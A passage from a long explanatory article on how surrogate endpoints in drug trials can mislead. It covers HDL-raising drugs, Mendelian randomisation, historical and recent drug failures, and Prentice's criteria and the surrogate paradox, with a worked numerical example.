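Dalcetrapib is the cleanest test of whether raising HDL prevents cardiovascular events, because it lowered LDL by only 1 percent and did not have torcetrapib's effect on blood pressure. It raised HDL by about 12 mg/dL. Based on the Danish figures, that should have prevented about 30 percent of events, but the trial's confidence interval excludes a reduction of more than 7 percent.

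The investigators worried that blocking CETP might itself be dangerous. If it were, evacetrapib and anacetrapib should have done more harm than torcetrapib, since both raised HDL far more. Neither increased deaths, and Schmidt and colleagues found that deaths were, if anything, less common on evacetrapib, with an odds ratio of 0.84 (0.71 to 1.00).

Anacetrapib did prevent some events, probably because it lowered LDL. In REVEAL, it lowered cholesterol carried outside HDL by about 17 mg/dL. Ray's rule predicts about 10 percent fewer events from that reduction, and the trial found 9 percent fewer. Anacetrapib also more than doubled HDL, which should have prevented well over half of events according to the Danish figures. It is harder to explain why evacetrapib, which lowered LDL by about as much, showed no benefit. Its trial stopped after a median of 26 months, and the benefit in REVEAL appeared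 only after the first two years, so the evacetrapib trial may have been too short to show one.

Niacin also raises HDL, though it isn't a CETP inhibitor, and it failed to help patients in two trials. In AIM-HIGH, doctors adjusted the other drugs so that both groups had similarly low LDL, which left HDL and triglycerides (a type of blood fat) as the main differences. The researchers stopped the trial after three years because niacin wasn't helping. In HPS2-THRIVE, patients took niacin with laropiprant, a drug that reduces the flushing niacin causes. Of these patients, 6.2 percent died, compared with 5.7 percent on placebo, a difference that chance could explain. They also had more diabetes, bleeding and infections.

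Torcetrapib probably failed both because it harmed patients through an effect unrelated to HDL and because the large rise in HDL did not protect them. Later drugs without the side effect were safer, but they did not show that raising HDL protects patients. A company that had looked only at torcetrapib's toxicity would have had good reason to expect dalcetrapib and evacetrapib to succeed, but both failed.

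### Inherited variants as a natural experiment

Researchers can also test whether HDL protects people without giving anyone a drug. A child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene, more or less at random. If a variant of the gene raises HDL, it does so regardless of whether the child later smokes, exercises or becomes rich. Comparing carriers with non-carriers is therefore a bit like comparing the two groups in a randomised trial. This method is called Mendelian randomisation, after Gregor Mendel, who worked out the rules of inheritance. On a logarithmic scale, the estimate is a simple ratio:

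$$\text{effect of HDL on risk} = \frac{\text{effect of the variant on risk}}{\text{effect of the variant on HDL}}.$$

The ratio is correct only if the variant affects risk solely through HDL. A variant that also lowers LDL breaks this condition, just as a drug in a trial does if it affects risk by another route.

Benjamin Voight and colleagues applied the method to heart attacks in 2012. They first studied a variant of the gene for endothelial lipase, an enzyme that breaks down HDL. *CANHEART* reports that about 2.6 percent of people carry the variant and have higher HDL. Based on observational data, the researchers expected carriers to have 13 percent lower odds of a heart attack (an odds ratio of 0.87). They found an odds ratio of 0.99 (0.88 to 1.11) among 20,913 people who had had heart attacks and 95,407 who had not.

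The next analysis combined 14 common variants into a genetic score. *High HDL-Cholesterol Paradox* gives its size as 12,482 cases and 41,331 controls. Observational studies suggested an odds ratio of 0.62 for a one-standard-deviation increase in HDL, but the genetic score gave 0.93 (0.68 to 1.26). For LDL, the same approach gave 2.13 (1.69 to 2.69), against 1.54 in observational studies, so the method can detect a causal risk factor. The genetic effect of LDL is probably larger because carriers have had higher levels since birth.

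The intervals for HDL are wide, and each only narrowly excludes the expected benefit, but evidence from other genes supports the result. In the Danish research, people with rare faults in the ABCA1 gene had HDL about 17 mg/dL lower all their lives. Their odds ratio for coronary disease was 0.93 (0.53 to 1.62), compared with the observational figure of 1.70. *HDL, Atherosclerosis, and Emerging Therapies* notes that people with Tangier disease, who have almost no HDL, do not have the marked excess of heart disease that doctors would expect.

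The most revealing variant is probably a rare one in SCARB1, the gene for the receptor the liver uses to take cholesterol out of HDL. *HDL Is Not Dead Yet* reports that carriers have more HDL cholesterol and also more coronary disease. A plausible explanation is that the liver can't remove the cholesterol from their HDL particles, so a high reading would be a sign of this failure.

### The case that HDL still matters

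Schmidt and colleagues disagree with part of this account. They used variants in and around the CETP gene to estimate what a drug would do if it blocked CETP and had no other effects. Lower CETP was associated with less coronary disease (odds ratio 0.95), heart failure and chronic kidney disease. It was also associated with more age-related macular degeneration (odds ratio 1.31), an eye disease that would be a side effect of every CETP inhibitor. They conclude that CETP is still a good target and that the compounds were at fault, because torcetrapib raised blood pressure and dalcetrapib was too weak.

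They then tried to separate the effects of HDL and LDL statistically. HDL appeared to account for the benefit, with an odds ratio of 0.85 for each standard deviation increase. This is the best genetic evidence that HDL protects people, but it depends heavily on the statistical model used to separate the effects, because variants near a single gene change many kinds of particle together. When the researchers replaced LDL with apolipoprotein B, which tracks the number of harmful particles, the protein also seemed to account for some of the benefit, but the estimate was too imprecise to be sure.

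Another possibility is that only some HDL particles protect people. In studies reviewed by *Quo Vadis after AEGIS*, cholesterol in medium-sized HDL particles was associated with lower risk and cholesterol in large ones with higher risk. A standard HDL reading adds them together, so a drug could raise the total mainly by adding cholesterol to particles that don't help. A more specific measurement might work as a surrogate, but no outcome trial has shown that one does.

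For HDL, the genetic evidence and the trials agree, but genetic support doesn't guarantee that a drug will work. Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is a particle similar to LDL, and strong genetic evidence links it to heart disease. In November 2026 researchers announced that the drug pelacarsen had lowered it by 78 percent in more than 8,300 patients with cardiovascular disease. The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reports that the time to a major cardiovascular event didn't change. Ray told Campbell that he still considers Lp(a) a cause of heart disease. He suggests that lowering it may help only patients with higher levels or other uncontrolled risks, or may take longer to work. A genetic variant acts from birth, while patients usually start a drug after decades of damage.

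### Obicetrapib and the PREVAIL trial

CETP inhibitors have now reached patients, but as drugs for lowering LDL. In September 2026 the European Commission approved obicetrapib, the first of these drugs to be approved anywhere. secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia; first approval worldwide* (2026), a summary of a filing by its developer NewAmsterdam Pharma, reports that the company must provide the final results of PREVAIL, its outcome trial, as a condition of approval. The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, approved the drug on 26 November. Its announcement, *Obicetrapib approved to lower LDL-cholesterol in adults with primary hypercholesterolaemia* (2026), cites two year-long trials in which obicetrapib reduced LDL by 36 and 33 percent compared with placebo. It lists high blood pressure among the side effects that may affect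 up to 1 in 10 people. Without a figure for placebo, this doesn't show that obicetrapib raises blood pressure as torcetrapib did.

PREVAIL has randomised more than 9,500 patients with cardiovascular disease whose LDL is too high despite treatment. NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026) planned an interim analysis for the last quarter of 2026 and expects the result in the first quarter of 2027. If the trial doesn't stop early, the company expects to finish it by the end of 2027, according to Barchart's *NewAmsterdam Pharma sets PREVAIL interim analysis for Q4 2026*. Executives have called the trends so far encouraging, but they have only seen combined data from the drug and placebo groups, which can't show whether the drug works.

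The company also reports 23 percent fewer cardiovascular events on obicetrapib in two earlier trials combined, and attributes 84.5 percent of that benefit to lower LDL and Lp(a). This is weak evidence because the trials lasted a year and were designed to measure cholesterol. The pelacarsen result also makes it harder to attribute part of the benefit to lower Lp(a).

PREVAIL will mainly test whether lowering LDL by blocking CETP helps as much as lowering it in other ways. If LDL starts at 100 mg/dL and falls by a third, Ray's rule predicts about 19 percent fewer events. A result near that would mean that LDL is a good surrogate for this drug and that more than doubling HDL, as obicetrapib does, adds little. A much smaller benefit would suggest that even a well-tested surrogate can mislead when a new kind of drug changes it. A much larger benefit would be a reason to study HDL again.

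## In what other ways have surrogate endpoints misled?

The CAST drugs and torcetrapib harmed patients through effects that their surrogates did not measure. Surrogates can also fail for other reasons, which Fleming and DeMets diagrammed in 1996. In their ideal case, the disease causes the outcome only through the surrogate and the treatment acts only on the surrogate, so the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect on patients. Four other diagrams, labelled A to D, show how real treatments can depart from this ideal.

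### The four diagrams

In diagram A, the disease affects the surrogate and the outcome by separate paths, so changing the surrogate does not change the outcome. The Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011), which records a talk by Fleming, gives an example from HIV. Pregnant women with fewer CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys, pass the infection to their babies more often. Interleukin-2 raises the CD4 count, but giving it late in pregnancy does not protect the baby, because the count does not affect transmission.

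In diagram B, the surrogate does contribute to the outcome, but so do other paths that the treatment doesn't affect, so the patient benefits less than the surrogate suggests. Fleming described a plan to test antibiotics against resistant gut bacteria that can enter the blood. A trial that counted bloodstream infections would have needed more than 1,000 patients, so researchers wanted to check instead whether the drug cleared the bacteria from the gut. But the bacteria also live on the skin, and a negative stool test doesn't prove that they are gone.

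In diagram C, the treatment works through a path that bypasses the surrogate, so the surrogate barely changes and a useful drug looks ineffective.

In diagram D, the treatment affects the outcome through a mechanism unrelated to the disease. Milrinone, a drug for severe heart failure, made the heart pump more strongly, and patients felt better and could exercise longer. DeMets's *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes* describes the trial that followed, in which 1,088 patients took milrinone or placebo. Milrinone raised the death rate by 28 percent.

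Fleming and DeMets thought that D was usually the most plausible explanation when a surrogate failed, but they described their matching of drugs to diagrams as speculation. Trial results alone can't show which diagram is right. Suppose a diabetes drug reduces heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 20 percent, exactly as its effect on blood sugar predicts. Lower blood sugar may account for all of the benefit, or the drug may also protect patients by a second route and harm them equally by a third. The trial shows only the net effect, so researchers also need biological evidence, such as the studies of adrenal cells and rats that helped explain torcetrapib.

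### Denser bone that broke more often

A given bone density reading did not mean the same thing in patients who took fluoride as it did in other patients. All four diagrams are drawn as if a reading means the same thing whatever produced it.

Osteoporosis makes bones thin and easy to break. For more than two decades, doctors treated it with sodium fluoride, which stimulates the growth of new bone. A trial published in 1990 enrolled 202 postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who had already broken vertebrae. Half took 75 mg of sodium fluoride a day, half took a placebo, and all took calcium. After four years, bone density on fluoride was 35 percent higher than on placebo in the lower spine and 12 percent higher at the neck of the thigh bone, but 4 percent lower in the shaft of the forearm.

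Women on fluoride had 163 new vertebral fractures and women on placebo had 136, a difference that chance could explain. But the fluoride group had 72 fractures elsewhere, compared with 24 in the placebo group. *Updated consumer risk assessment of fluoride in food and drinking water*, a European safety review, gives the relative risk of these other fractures as 3.2 (1.8 to 5.6). Only about two thirds of the women completed the trial, and many on fluoride had leg pain, which the reviewers interpret as a sign of incomplete fractures.

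A density scan measures how much mineral a bone contains, which normally increases with the bone's strength. Sogaard, Mosekilde and colleagues (1994), in *Marked decrease in trabecular bone quality after five years of sodium fluoride*, measured strength directly in small samples taken from the pelvis before and after treatment. In 14 patients who had taken fluoride for five years, strength had fallen by 45 percent, and strength relative to mineral content by 58 percent. In 12 patients treated for one year, the decline was small enough to be due to chance. The study had no untreated group, and the part of the pelvis it sampled bears little weight, but ageing alone is unlikely to cause so large a loss in five years.

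Fluoride also put the new bone in the wrong places. The inside of a vertebra is mostly spongy bone, which gained a lot of mineral. The shafts of the arms and legs depend on a hard outer shell, and the forearm reading suggests that this shell lost some mineral.

The 1990 trial used a high dose, but the wider evidence is similar. Cochrane's *Fluoride can increase bone mineral density at the lumbar spine* pooled 11 trials with 1,429 participants. After four years, fluoride had raised spine density by 16 percent without clearly reducing vertebral fractures (relative risk 0.90, interval 0.71 to 1.14). It had also raised the risk of other fractures (relative risk 1.85, interval 1.36 to 2.50), especially at high doses. After two years, that relative risk was only 1.2 (0.68 to 2.1), so a two-year trial could easily have missed the harm.

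### Pushing a useful marker further

Some surrogates work over part of their range and mislead when doctors push them beyond it. HbA1c is the share of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, that has sugar attached. It reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months, and lowering it can greatly help people with diabetes. DeMets describes a trial in which 1,441 patients received either tight or ordinary control of their blood sugar. Over an average of six years, tight control reduced visual impairment and the need for laser surgery on the eyes. Early in the trial, though, tiny bulges in the vessels of the retina, another surrogate, had seemed to get worse under tight control.

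The ACCORD trial tested whether doctors should go further and aim for normal blood sugar. It enrolled 10,251 people in the United States and Canada who had type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease. One group aimed for an HbA1c below 6 percent, roughly the normal range, and the other for 7.0 to 7.9 percent. The groups reached about 6.4 and 7.5 percent. After three and a half years, 257 patients had died under intensive treatment and 203 under standard treatment, a hazard ratio of 1.22 (1.01 to 1.46). The researchers stopped the intensive treatment early.

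Nobody has established why these patients died. Episodes of dangerously low blood sugar were about three times as common under intensive treatment, and many patients gained a lot of weight. They also took more drugs in more combinations, any of which could have caused harm. The true excess in deaths could be smaller than the trial estimated, since the confidence interval only just excludes no effect, and two similar trials from the same period, ADVANCE and VADT, did not find more deaths. But none of the three found that pushing blood sugar towards normal reduced deaths, which doctors had hoped for because HbA1c correlates with mortality.

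A trial in kidney patients shows more precisely how a correlation can break down in this way. Failing kidneys make too little of the hormone that stimulates red blood cell production, so people on dialysis become anaemic. Epoetin replaces the hormone, and standard doses partly restore the haematocrit, the share of blood volume made up of red cells. To test whether doses high enough to make the haematocrit normal would prevent deaths and heart attacks, researchers randomised 1,233 dialysis patients with heart disease to either those doses or standard ones.

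In both groups, patients with a haematocrit ten points higher had about a 30 percent lower risk of death. High doses raised the haematocrit by an average of nearly ten points, so Fleming calculated that they should have cut deaths by at least 25 percent. Instead, the death rate was 30 percent higher than on standard doses. For deaths and heart attacks combined, the confidence interval for the risk ratio ran from 0.9 to 1.9, so the harm could have been due to chance, but the predicted benefit is hard to reconcile with the data.

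Fleming attributes the extra deaths to off-pathway effects, probably including blood clots. The correlation inside each group most likely arose because patients who are less ill respond better to epoetin, so they reach a higher haematocrit and also live longer. The same confounding made easily suppressed heartbeats look protective in CAST. A higher haematocrit therefore indicated a healthier patient within each group, even though the dose that raised it more was the worse one.

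Some diabetes drugs have also caused harm while lowering HbA1c as intended. Troglitazone was taken off the market because it caused serious liver damage, and Fleming adds that rosiglitazone and muraglitazar appeared to increase deaths, strokes and heart attacks. FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* still lists HbA1c as sufficient for full approval in type 1 and type 2 diabetes.

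### A drug that worked without changing the marker

The best-known false alarm that an outcome trial has exposed involved interferon-gamma. Children with chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited disorder, have white blood cells that engulf bacteria but can't kill them properly, so they get serious infections. Researchers hoped interferon-gamma would help the cells kill the bacteria.

Fleming recalled that the researchers first planned to use bacterial killing, measured in the laboratory, as the endpoint because they were reluctant to give half of the children three placebo injections a week for a long time. But they worried that this measure might mislead them, so they ran a 12-month trial in 128 patients that counted infections. Interferon-gamma reduced serious infections by about 70 percent but had no effect on bacterial killing. Under their first plan, the researchers would have concluded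 that the drug did not work.

Why the drug works is still unclear. Fleming suggested that it may improve killing too slightly for the test to detect, or that it may help antibiotics enter the cells. If it works through the antibiotics, the case fits diagram C. If it improves killing slightly, it does act through the surrogate, and the laboratory test was too crude.

A result like this is reliable only if the trial is large enough. In a study of vesnarinone, another heart failure drug, the 60 mg dose improved neither symptoms nor exercise tolerance, but only 13 of 239 patients died, compared with 33 of 238 on placebo. It looked like another drug that saved lives without changing the marker. A second trial then randomised 3,833 patients to 60 mg, 30 mg or placebo, and about 23 percent died on 60 mg compared with 19 percent on placebo. The large benefit in the first study was probably due to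 chance, since it recorded only 46 deaths in these two groups.

### Venetoclax, voxelotor and obeticholic acid

Drugs have continued to fail in these ways, although the recent cases are not all equally clear.

Venetoclax makes some cancer cells more likely to die. The BELLINI trial added it or a placebo to standard treatment in 291 patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The surrogate was progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. Its median was 22 months on venetoclax and 11 months on placebo. But by early 2019, 41 of 194 patients on venetoclax had died (21 percent), compared with 11 of 97 on placebo (11 percent), and fatal infections accounted for some of the difference. With longer follow-up, the hazard ratio for death fell from about 2 to about 1.2, a difference that chance could explain. BELLINI is therefore good evidence that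 doubling progression-free survival didn't lengthen lives, and weaker evidence that venetoclax shortened them.

The same drug is an established treatment for chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, another blood cancer. McIntyre's *Surrogate endpoints* (2024) cites this contrast to show that a surrogate's value varies between diseases. It adds that progression-free survival predicts survival much better in some leukaemias than in solid tumours.

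In sickle cell disease, haemoglobin molecules clump together after they release their oxygen. The clumps make red cells stiff and sickle-shaped, so the cells block small vessels and break apart early. Voxelotor prevents clumping by keeping haemoglobin attached to oxygen for longer. In the trial behind its accelerated approval in 2019, haemoglobin rose by more than 1 gram per decilitre in 51 percent of patients on the higher dose and 7 percent on placebo. Pfizer withdrew the drug worldwide in September 2024 because later data showed more painful blockages and deaths among patients taking it. In one trial of 236 children, eight died on voxelotor and two on placebo.

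One possible explanation resembles the fluoride case. Haemoglobin that holds on to its oxygen releases less of it to the tissues, so an extra gram may help a patient on voxelotor less than it would help someone not taking the drug. Some haematologists raised this worry before the drug reached the market. However, there were only ten deaths, and several of the children died of infections, including malaria, so the trial's setting may also have mattered. The FDA's table still lists haemoglobin response for sickle cell disease, with voxelotor's mechanism beside it, although the agency's stated policy is to remove a surrogate once confirmatory trials fail.

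Obeticholic acid is a drug for primary biliary cholangitis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the bile ducts and bile builds up in the liver. The disease raises blood levels of the enzyme alkaline phosphatase. The FDA granted the drug accelerated approval in 2016 because it lowered the enzyme, and required a further trial to verify the benefit. In September 2024, FDA reviewers found that this trial did not show that the drug worked, MDedge reported. Intercept, the manufacturer, had argued that patients on placebo could switch to the drug by prescription, which blurred the comparison.

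Data from the same trial also showed serious liver injuries in patients without cirrhosis, the advanced scarring that the disease can cause. BioSpace's *Intercept’s Troubled Drug Ocaliva Linked to ‘Serious Liver Injury’* reports that, among the patients the drug was meant for, 7 of the 81 who took it needed a liver transplant and 4 died, compared with 1 transplant and 1 death among the 68 on placebo. Chance would produce a gap in transplants this wide about 7 percent of the time, but deaths were also more common among those who took the drug. Intercept withdrew the drug from the US market in September 2025 at the FDA's request, though it disagreed with the agency's view of the drug's benefits and risks, according to Fierce Pharma's *Intercept, after many setbacks, pulls liver disease drug Ocaliva in US*.

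The FDA still lists alkaline phosphatase, combined with bilirubin, a waste product that the liver normally clears, as an acceptable basis for accelerated approval in this disease. It approved two newer drugs, elafibranor and seladelpar, on that basis in 2024. Obeticholic acid's failure doesn't show that they will fail, because they act on different receptors, but we also can't conclude from lower enzyme levels that they will prevent transplants.

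### Markers that worked, and for which drugs

A surrogate that predicts benefit for one kind of treatment may not do so for another, as cholesterol treatments show. Fleming described an analysis of 50 trials of early treatments, including diet, resins, fibrates and hormones. The treatments lowered LDL cholesterol by about 10 percent and reduced deaths from coronary heart disease, but other deaths increased and overall survival did not change. Statins later lowered LDL by about 30 percent, and patients lived longer.

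Part of the difference is how much the drugs lowered LDL. A 10 percent reduction from, say, 150 mg/dL is 15 mg/dL, which on Ray's rule prevents about 9 percent of cardiovascular events, so fairly mild side effects could cancel the gain in survival. The drugs' other effects account for the rest, since lower LDL doesn't explain an increase in deaths from other causes. Both groups of drugs improved the same marker, but the change was a good guide to survival only for statins. Fleming uses "bridging" to mean applying a marker validated with one type of drug to a new type that may work differently. Bridging failed with torcetrapib, which also lowered LDL.

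Blood pressure has worked as a surrogate across different drugs better than almost any other marker. In the SHEP trial, 4,736 older people with high systolic pressure took either placebo or a low dose of a diuretic, with a second drug if they needed it. Over five years, 5.2 percent of the treated group and 8.2 percent of the placebo group had a stroke. Several other classes of drug have also lowered blood pressure and prevented strokes, and the FDA's table marks the surrogate as "mechanism agnostic". But the class of drug can still matter. In a later trial, ALLHAT, the blood pressure drug doxazosin produced about twice as much heart failure as a diuretic. Systolic pressure was only 2 or 3 mm Hg higher on doxazosin, far too little to explain a doubling.

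The case for the amount of HIV in the blood as a surrogate is simpler, because the virus causes the disease. The FDA accepts undetectable virus as the basis for full approval of antiviral drugs. Fleming was more cautious in 2011, writing that suppressing the virus for a year was probably a reliable guide to preventing AIDS and death in patients with very low CD4 counts. A surrogate would save more time in other patients, who may take years to fall ill.

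In December 2025 the FDA accepted the two-year change in hip bone density as a validated surrogate for new osteoporosis drugs in postmenopausal women. Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials*, analysed 22 placebo-controlled trials with 122,235 participants. The more a drug raised hip density, the more fractures it prevented. The researchers calculated that density must rise over two years by 1.4 percentage points more than on placebo to predict fewer vertebral fractures with 95 percent confidence. For all fractures that cause symptoms, the difference must be 2.0 points.

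Vilaca and colleagues conclude that a drug's effect on bone density predicts its effect on fractures regardless of how the drug works, but 17 of their 22 trials tested drugs that slow bone breakdown. One of the other five tested odanacatib, which prevented about as many fractures as its effect on density predicted. Merck abandoned it anyway because it increased strokes.

The analysis did not include fluoride, which would probably have passed the new test. In the 1990 trial, fluoride raised density by 10 to 12 percent at two sites in the hip over four years, and even half of that gain would have been well above the threshold. Its effect at the hip may have been smaller in other trials. *Efficacy and Safety of Postmenopausal Osteoporosis Treatments*, which compares treatments across many trials, ranks fluoride first for raising density in the spine but among the weaker treatments at the hip.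 A company testing a similar drug today would still record fractures as side effects, but it would measure density after two years, and in the pooled fluoride trials the extra fractures became clear only after four.

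## How can a treatment improve a good predictor and worsen the outcome?

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out the conditions a measurement must meet before a trial can safely use it in place of the outcome. Researchers can rarely show that a measurement meets them, so later statisticians asked a narrower question: when can a drug harm patients overall, even though it improves a surrogate and that improvement helps them?

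### Prentice's criteria

Researchers who use a surrogate test whether a treatment changes it and read the result as a verdict on the outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, reserved the word "surrogate" for measurements that make this step valid. Let $T$ be the treatment (1 for the drug, 0 for the comparison), $S$ the surrogate and $Y$ the outcome. The main criterion is

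$$P(Y \mid S, T) = P(Y \mid S).$$

Once we know the value of a patient's surrogate, learning which treatment the patient received should not change our prediction of the outcome. Prentice stated this condition in terms of event rates over time, so the death rate at any moment may depend on all the surrogate readings up to then, but not otherwise on the treatment. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, $P(Y \mid S) \neq P(Y)$. And the treatment's changes to the surrogate must not cancel out, as they would if they lowered some patients' risk exactly as much as they raised others'.

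Prentice's main illustration is breast cancer screening, which researchers hoped to judge by counting advanced cancers instead of waiting for deaths. Under the main criterion, screening must not change the rate of death from breast cancer among women who have an advanced cancer or among women who don't. If the definition of "advanced" is too narrow, some of the cancers it leaves out will be fatal, and screening may change how many. If it is too broad, it will include cancers that are less deadly when screening catches them. A definition that avoids both problems may not exist.

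A surrogate also meets the criterion only for the treatments being compared. Prentice notes that smoking records might meet it in a trial of anti-smoking classes but not in a trial of a drug meant to prevent lung cancer.

### Why the criterion is hard to check

Checking the criterion requires a trial that recorded both the surrogate and the outcome. By then researchers know what the treatment does to the outcome and no longer need the surrogate. For the next drug, they have to argue that the same relation will hold. Prentice thought that data could test the criterion but that researchers would usually need biological reasons as well, and was "somewhat pessimistic" about the idea. One reason was the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, in which the two groups clearly differed in blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol but did not show the expected difference in deaths from heart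 disease. Prentice suggested that lowering a risk factor may take years to have a benefit and may never make up for earlier damage.

The criterion also requires a difference to be exactly zero, which no data set can prove. In a small trial, even a large leftover effect of the treatment can miss statistical significance, so a bad surrogate passes easily. Sometimes the data do reject the criterion. *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (2026) examines whether patients' CD4 count at week 20 could stand in for a later count. Among patients with the same week-20 count and similar characteristics at the start, the later count still differed by about 37 cells between treatments (p = 0.006). Assuming the criterion anyway made the estimate of the treatment effect much more precise, but moved it far from the estimate that didn't rely on the criterion.

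Assuming that a treatment affects the outcome only through the predictor is tempting because it makes estimates more precise. According to *On the use of surrogate end points in randomized trials*, researchers calculated that a breast cancer trial using predictors of death would give nearly three times as much information about mortality as a trial that observed deaths. The paper accepts the calculation but faults Prentice's criterion, because much of the extra information comes from that assumption. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice".

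### The surrogate paradox

Doctors might settle for a surrogate that at least gets the direction right. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, showed that even this can fail for surrogates that meet Prentice's criterion or several later ones, and named the failure the surrogate paradox. Write $\text{ACE}$ for an average causal effect, so that $\text{ACE}(T \to Y)$ is the average outcome if everyone took the drug minus the average if nobody did. If higher values of $S$ and $Y$ are better, the paradox occurs when

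$$\text{ACE}(T \to S) > 0, \qquad \text{ACE}(S \to Y) > 0, \qquad \text{ACE}(T \to Y) < 0.$$

The middle term is the effect of changing the surrogate itself, so the definition excludes mere correlates like yellow fingers.

Tyler VanderWeele (2013) identified three ways this paradox can arise, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists as questions to ask about any proposed surrogate. The treatment may harm patients in a way that doesn't involve the surrogate. A confounder may produce the association between the surrogate and the outcome. Or the treatment may change the surrogate in some people, while the surrogate affects the outcome in others.

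### A worked example

Suppose a drug raises a blood measurement $S$, and doctors give each patient a health score $Y$. Each patient also has a hidden level of fitness $U$, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The invented relations are

$$S = 10 + 2T + 3U,$$

$$Y = 50 + 0.5S + 2U - 1.5T.$$

In the first equation, the drug adds 2 to the blood measurement and each unit of fitness adds 3. In the second, each unit of $S$ adds half a point of health and each unit of fitness adds 2 points directly. The drug also takes away 1.5 points by a route that has nothing to do with $S$. Here is what happens to three patients:

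| Patient | $S$ without drug | $S$ with drug | $Y$ without drug | $Y$ with drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail ($U=-1$) | 7 | 9 | 51.5 | 51.0 |
| Average ($U=0$) | 10 | 12 | 55.0 | 54.5 |
| Fit ($U=1$) | 13 | 15 | 58.5 | 58.0 |

Within either arm, $S$ predicts $Y$ perfectly. Between the frail and the fit patient, $S$ rises by 6 and $Y$ by 7, or about 1.17 points of health per unit of $S$. The equations show where this slope comes from. Patients in the same arm differ only in fitness, so a patient whose $S$ is one unit higher is a third of a unit fitter. The higher $S$ adds 0.5 and the extra fitness adds $2 \times \tfrac{1}{3}$:

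$$0.5 + \frac{2}{3} = \frac{3.5}{3} \approx 1.17.$$

An analyst who sees the drug raise $S$ by 2 will therefore predict a gain of $2 \times 1.17 = 2.33$ points. The real effect is $0.5 \times 2 - 1.5 = -0.5$, and every patient in the table loses half a point. The prediction is off by 2.83 points, which split into two parts:

$$\underbrace{2.33}_{\text{predicted}} - \underbrace{1.33}_{\text{confounding}} - \underbrace{1.5}_{\text{off-pathway}} = \underbrace{-0.5}_{\text{actual}}.$$

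The 1.33 is $2 \times \tfrac{2}{3}$. The analyst attributed the benefit of fitness to $S$, but the drug doesn't make anyone fitter. Cardiologists made this kind of error about HDL. The 1.5 comes from the kind of error behind CAST.

In this example, only the off-pathway effect turns benefit into harm. Without it, the drug would add 1 point of health, less than half of what the analyst predicted. If there had been no confounding, the analyst would have predicted only 1 point, but the drug would have done just as much harm.

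Whether a higher dose helps depends on how much the side effect grows with it. If a doubled dose raises $S$ by 4 and the side effect stays at 1.5, patients gain half a point. If the side effect doubles too, they lose one point. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* draws this distinction for cancer drugs. When a lethal toxicity is unrelated to the surrogate, improving the surrogate further can still lengthen lives, but a toxicity that grows in step with the improvement may cancel the benefit.

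### Which of the two errors can an experiment remove?

Randomising the drug makes the two arms equally fit on average, but it does not remove the confounding. Patients within each arm still differ in fitness, and the slope of 1.17 comes from those differences. Adjusting for fitness wouldn't help here either, because two equally fit patients in the same arm always have the same $S$, so we can't compare patients who differ only in $S$.

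The experimenter has to change $S$ at random by some other means that affects health only through $S$. If a special diet raised $S$ by 2 and did nothing else, health would rise by 1 point, and the experimenter would learn that the true slope is 0.5. The geneticists who studied HDL used inherited variants in much the same way.

With the correct slope, the prediction for the drug drops from 2.33 to 1, which is still wrong by 1.5. No experiment that changes only $S$ can explain the remaining error. Experimenters could detect it by combining the drug with something that lowers $S$ back to its old level and measuring health, which would fall by 1.5 points. If researchers know the side route, they can monitor it, as torcetrapib's developers could with blood pressure. Chemists can also look for a molecule without the side effect, as they did for the later CETP inhibitors.

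Confounding can also cancel a treatment effect that bypasses the surrogate, which makes Prentice's criterion hold by accident. In *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017) construct a case in which a drug raises $S$ by 1 and each unit of $S$ adds 1 point to health, but the drug also removes 2 points by another route, so patients lose 1 point overall. A hidden trait raises $S$ and damages health. Treated patients need less of that trait to reach a given $S$, which adds 2 points to their health and exactly offsets the side effect, so treated and untreated patients with equal $S$ do equally well.

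In this case, patients with a higher $S$ are in worse health and the drug raises $S$, so an analyst who relied on the observed pattern would correctly predict harm. But a doctor who knew from experiments that raising $S$ improves health would wrongly predict a benefit. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that comparing patients who happen to have the same surrogate value differs from setting that value by experiment.

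### When the drug and the marker help different people

The paradox can occur even when the drug affects the outcome only through the surrogate. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) reproduces an example from Chen and colleagues about an imaginary heart drug, where $S$ is whether a patient's heart rhythm is steady and $Y$ is whether the patient survives.

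Thirty percent of the patients need a steady rhythm to survive. With one, 98 percent of them live, and without one they all die. The other 70 percent have a 98 or 99 percent chance of surviving with or without one. The drug raises the share of patients with a steady rhythm from 2 to 99 percent among those who don't need it, but lowers the share from 98 to 79 percent among those who do.

Overall, the drug raises the share of patients with a steady rhythm from 31 to 93 percent. Survival would be 30 percentage points higher if everyone's rhythm were steady than if nobody's were. Multiplying the drug's 62-point effect on rhythm by rhythm's 30-point effect on survival gives a predicted gain of about 19 points. But survival falls from 97.4 to 92.5 percent, by coincidence about the same loss as in CAST. The prediction fails because the two effects are averages that describe different people.

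A trial that recorded deaths would expose the problem. Among patients with an unsteady rhythm, about 97 percent survive without the drug and only 10 percent with it, because the drug leaves an unsteady rhythm mostly in people who can't survive one. The surrogate therefore fails Prentice's criterion.

### Conditions that exclude the paradox

In 2002, Jeremy Taylor and Yue Wang proposed three conditions that together guarantee a treatment does not harm patients on average. Here $\mu_1(s)$ is the average outcome of treated patients whose surrogate equals $s$, and $\mu_0(s)$ is the same average for untreated patients.

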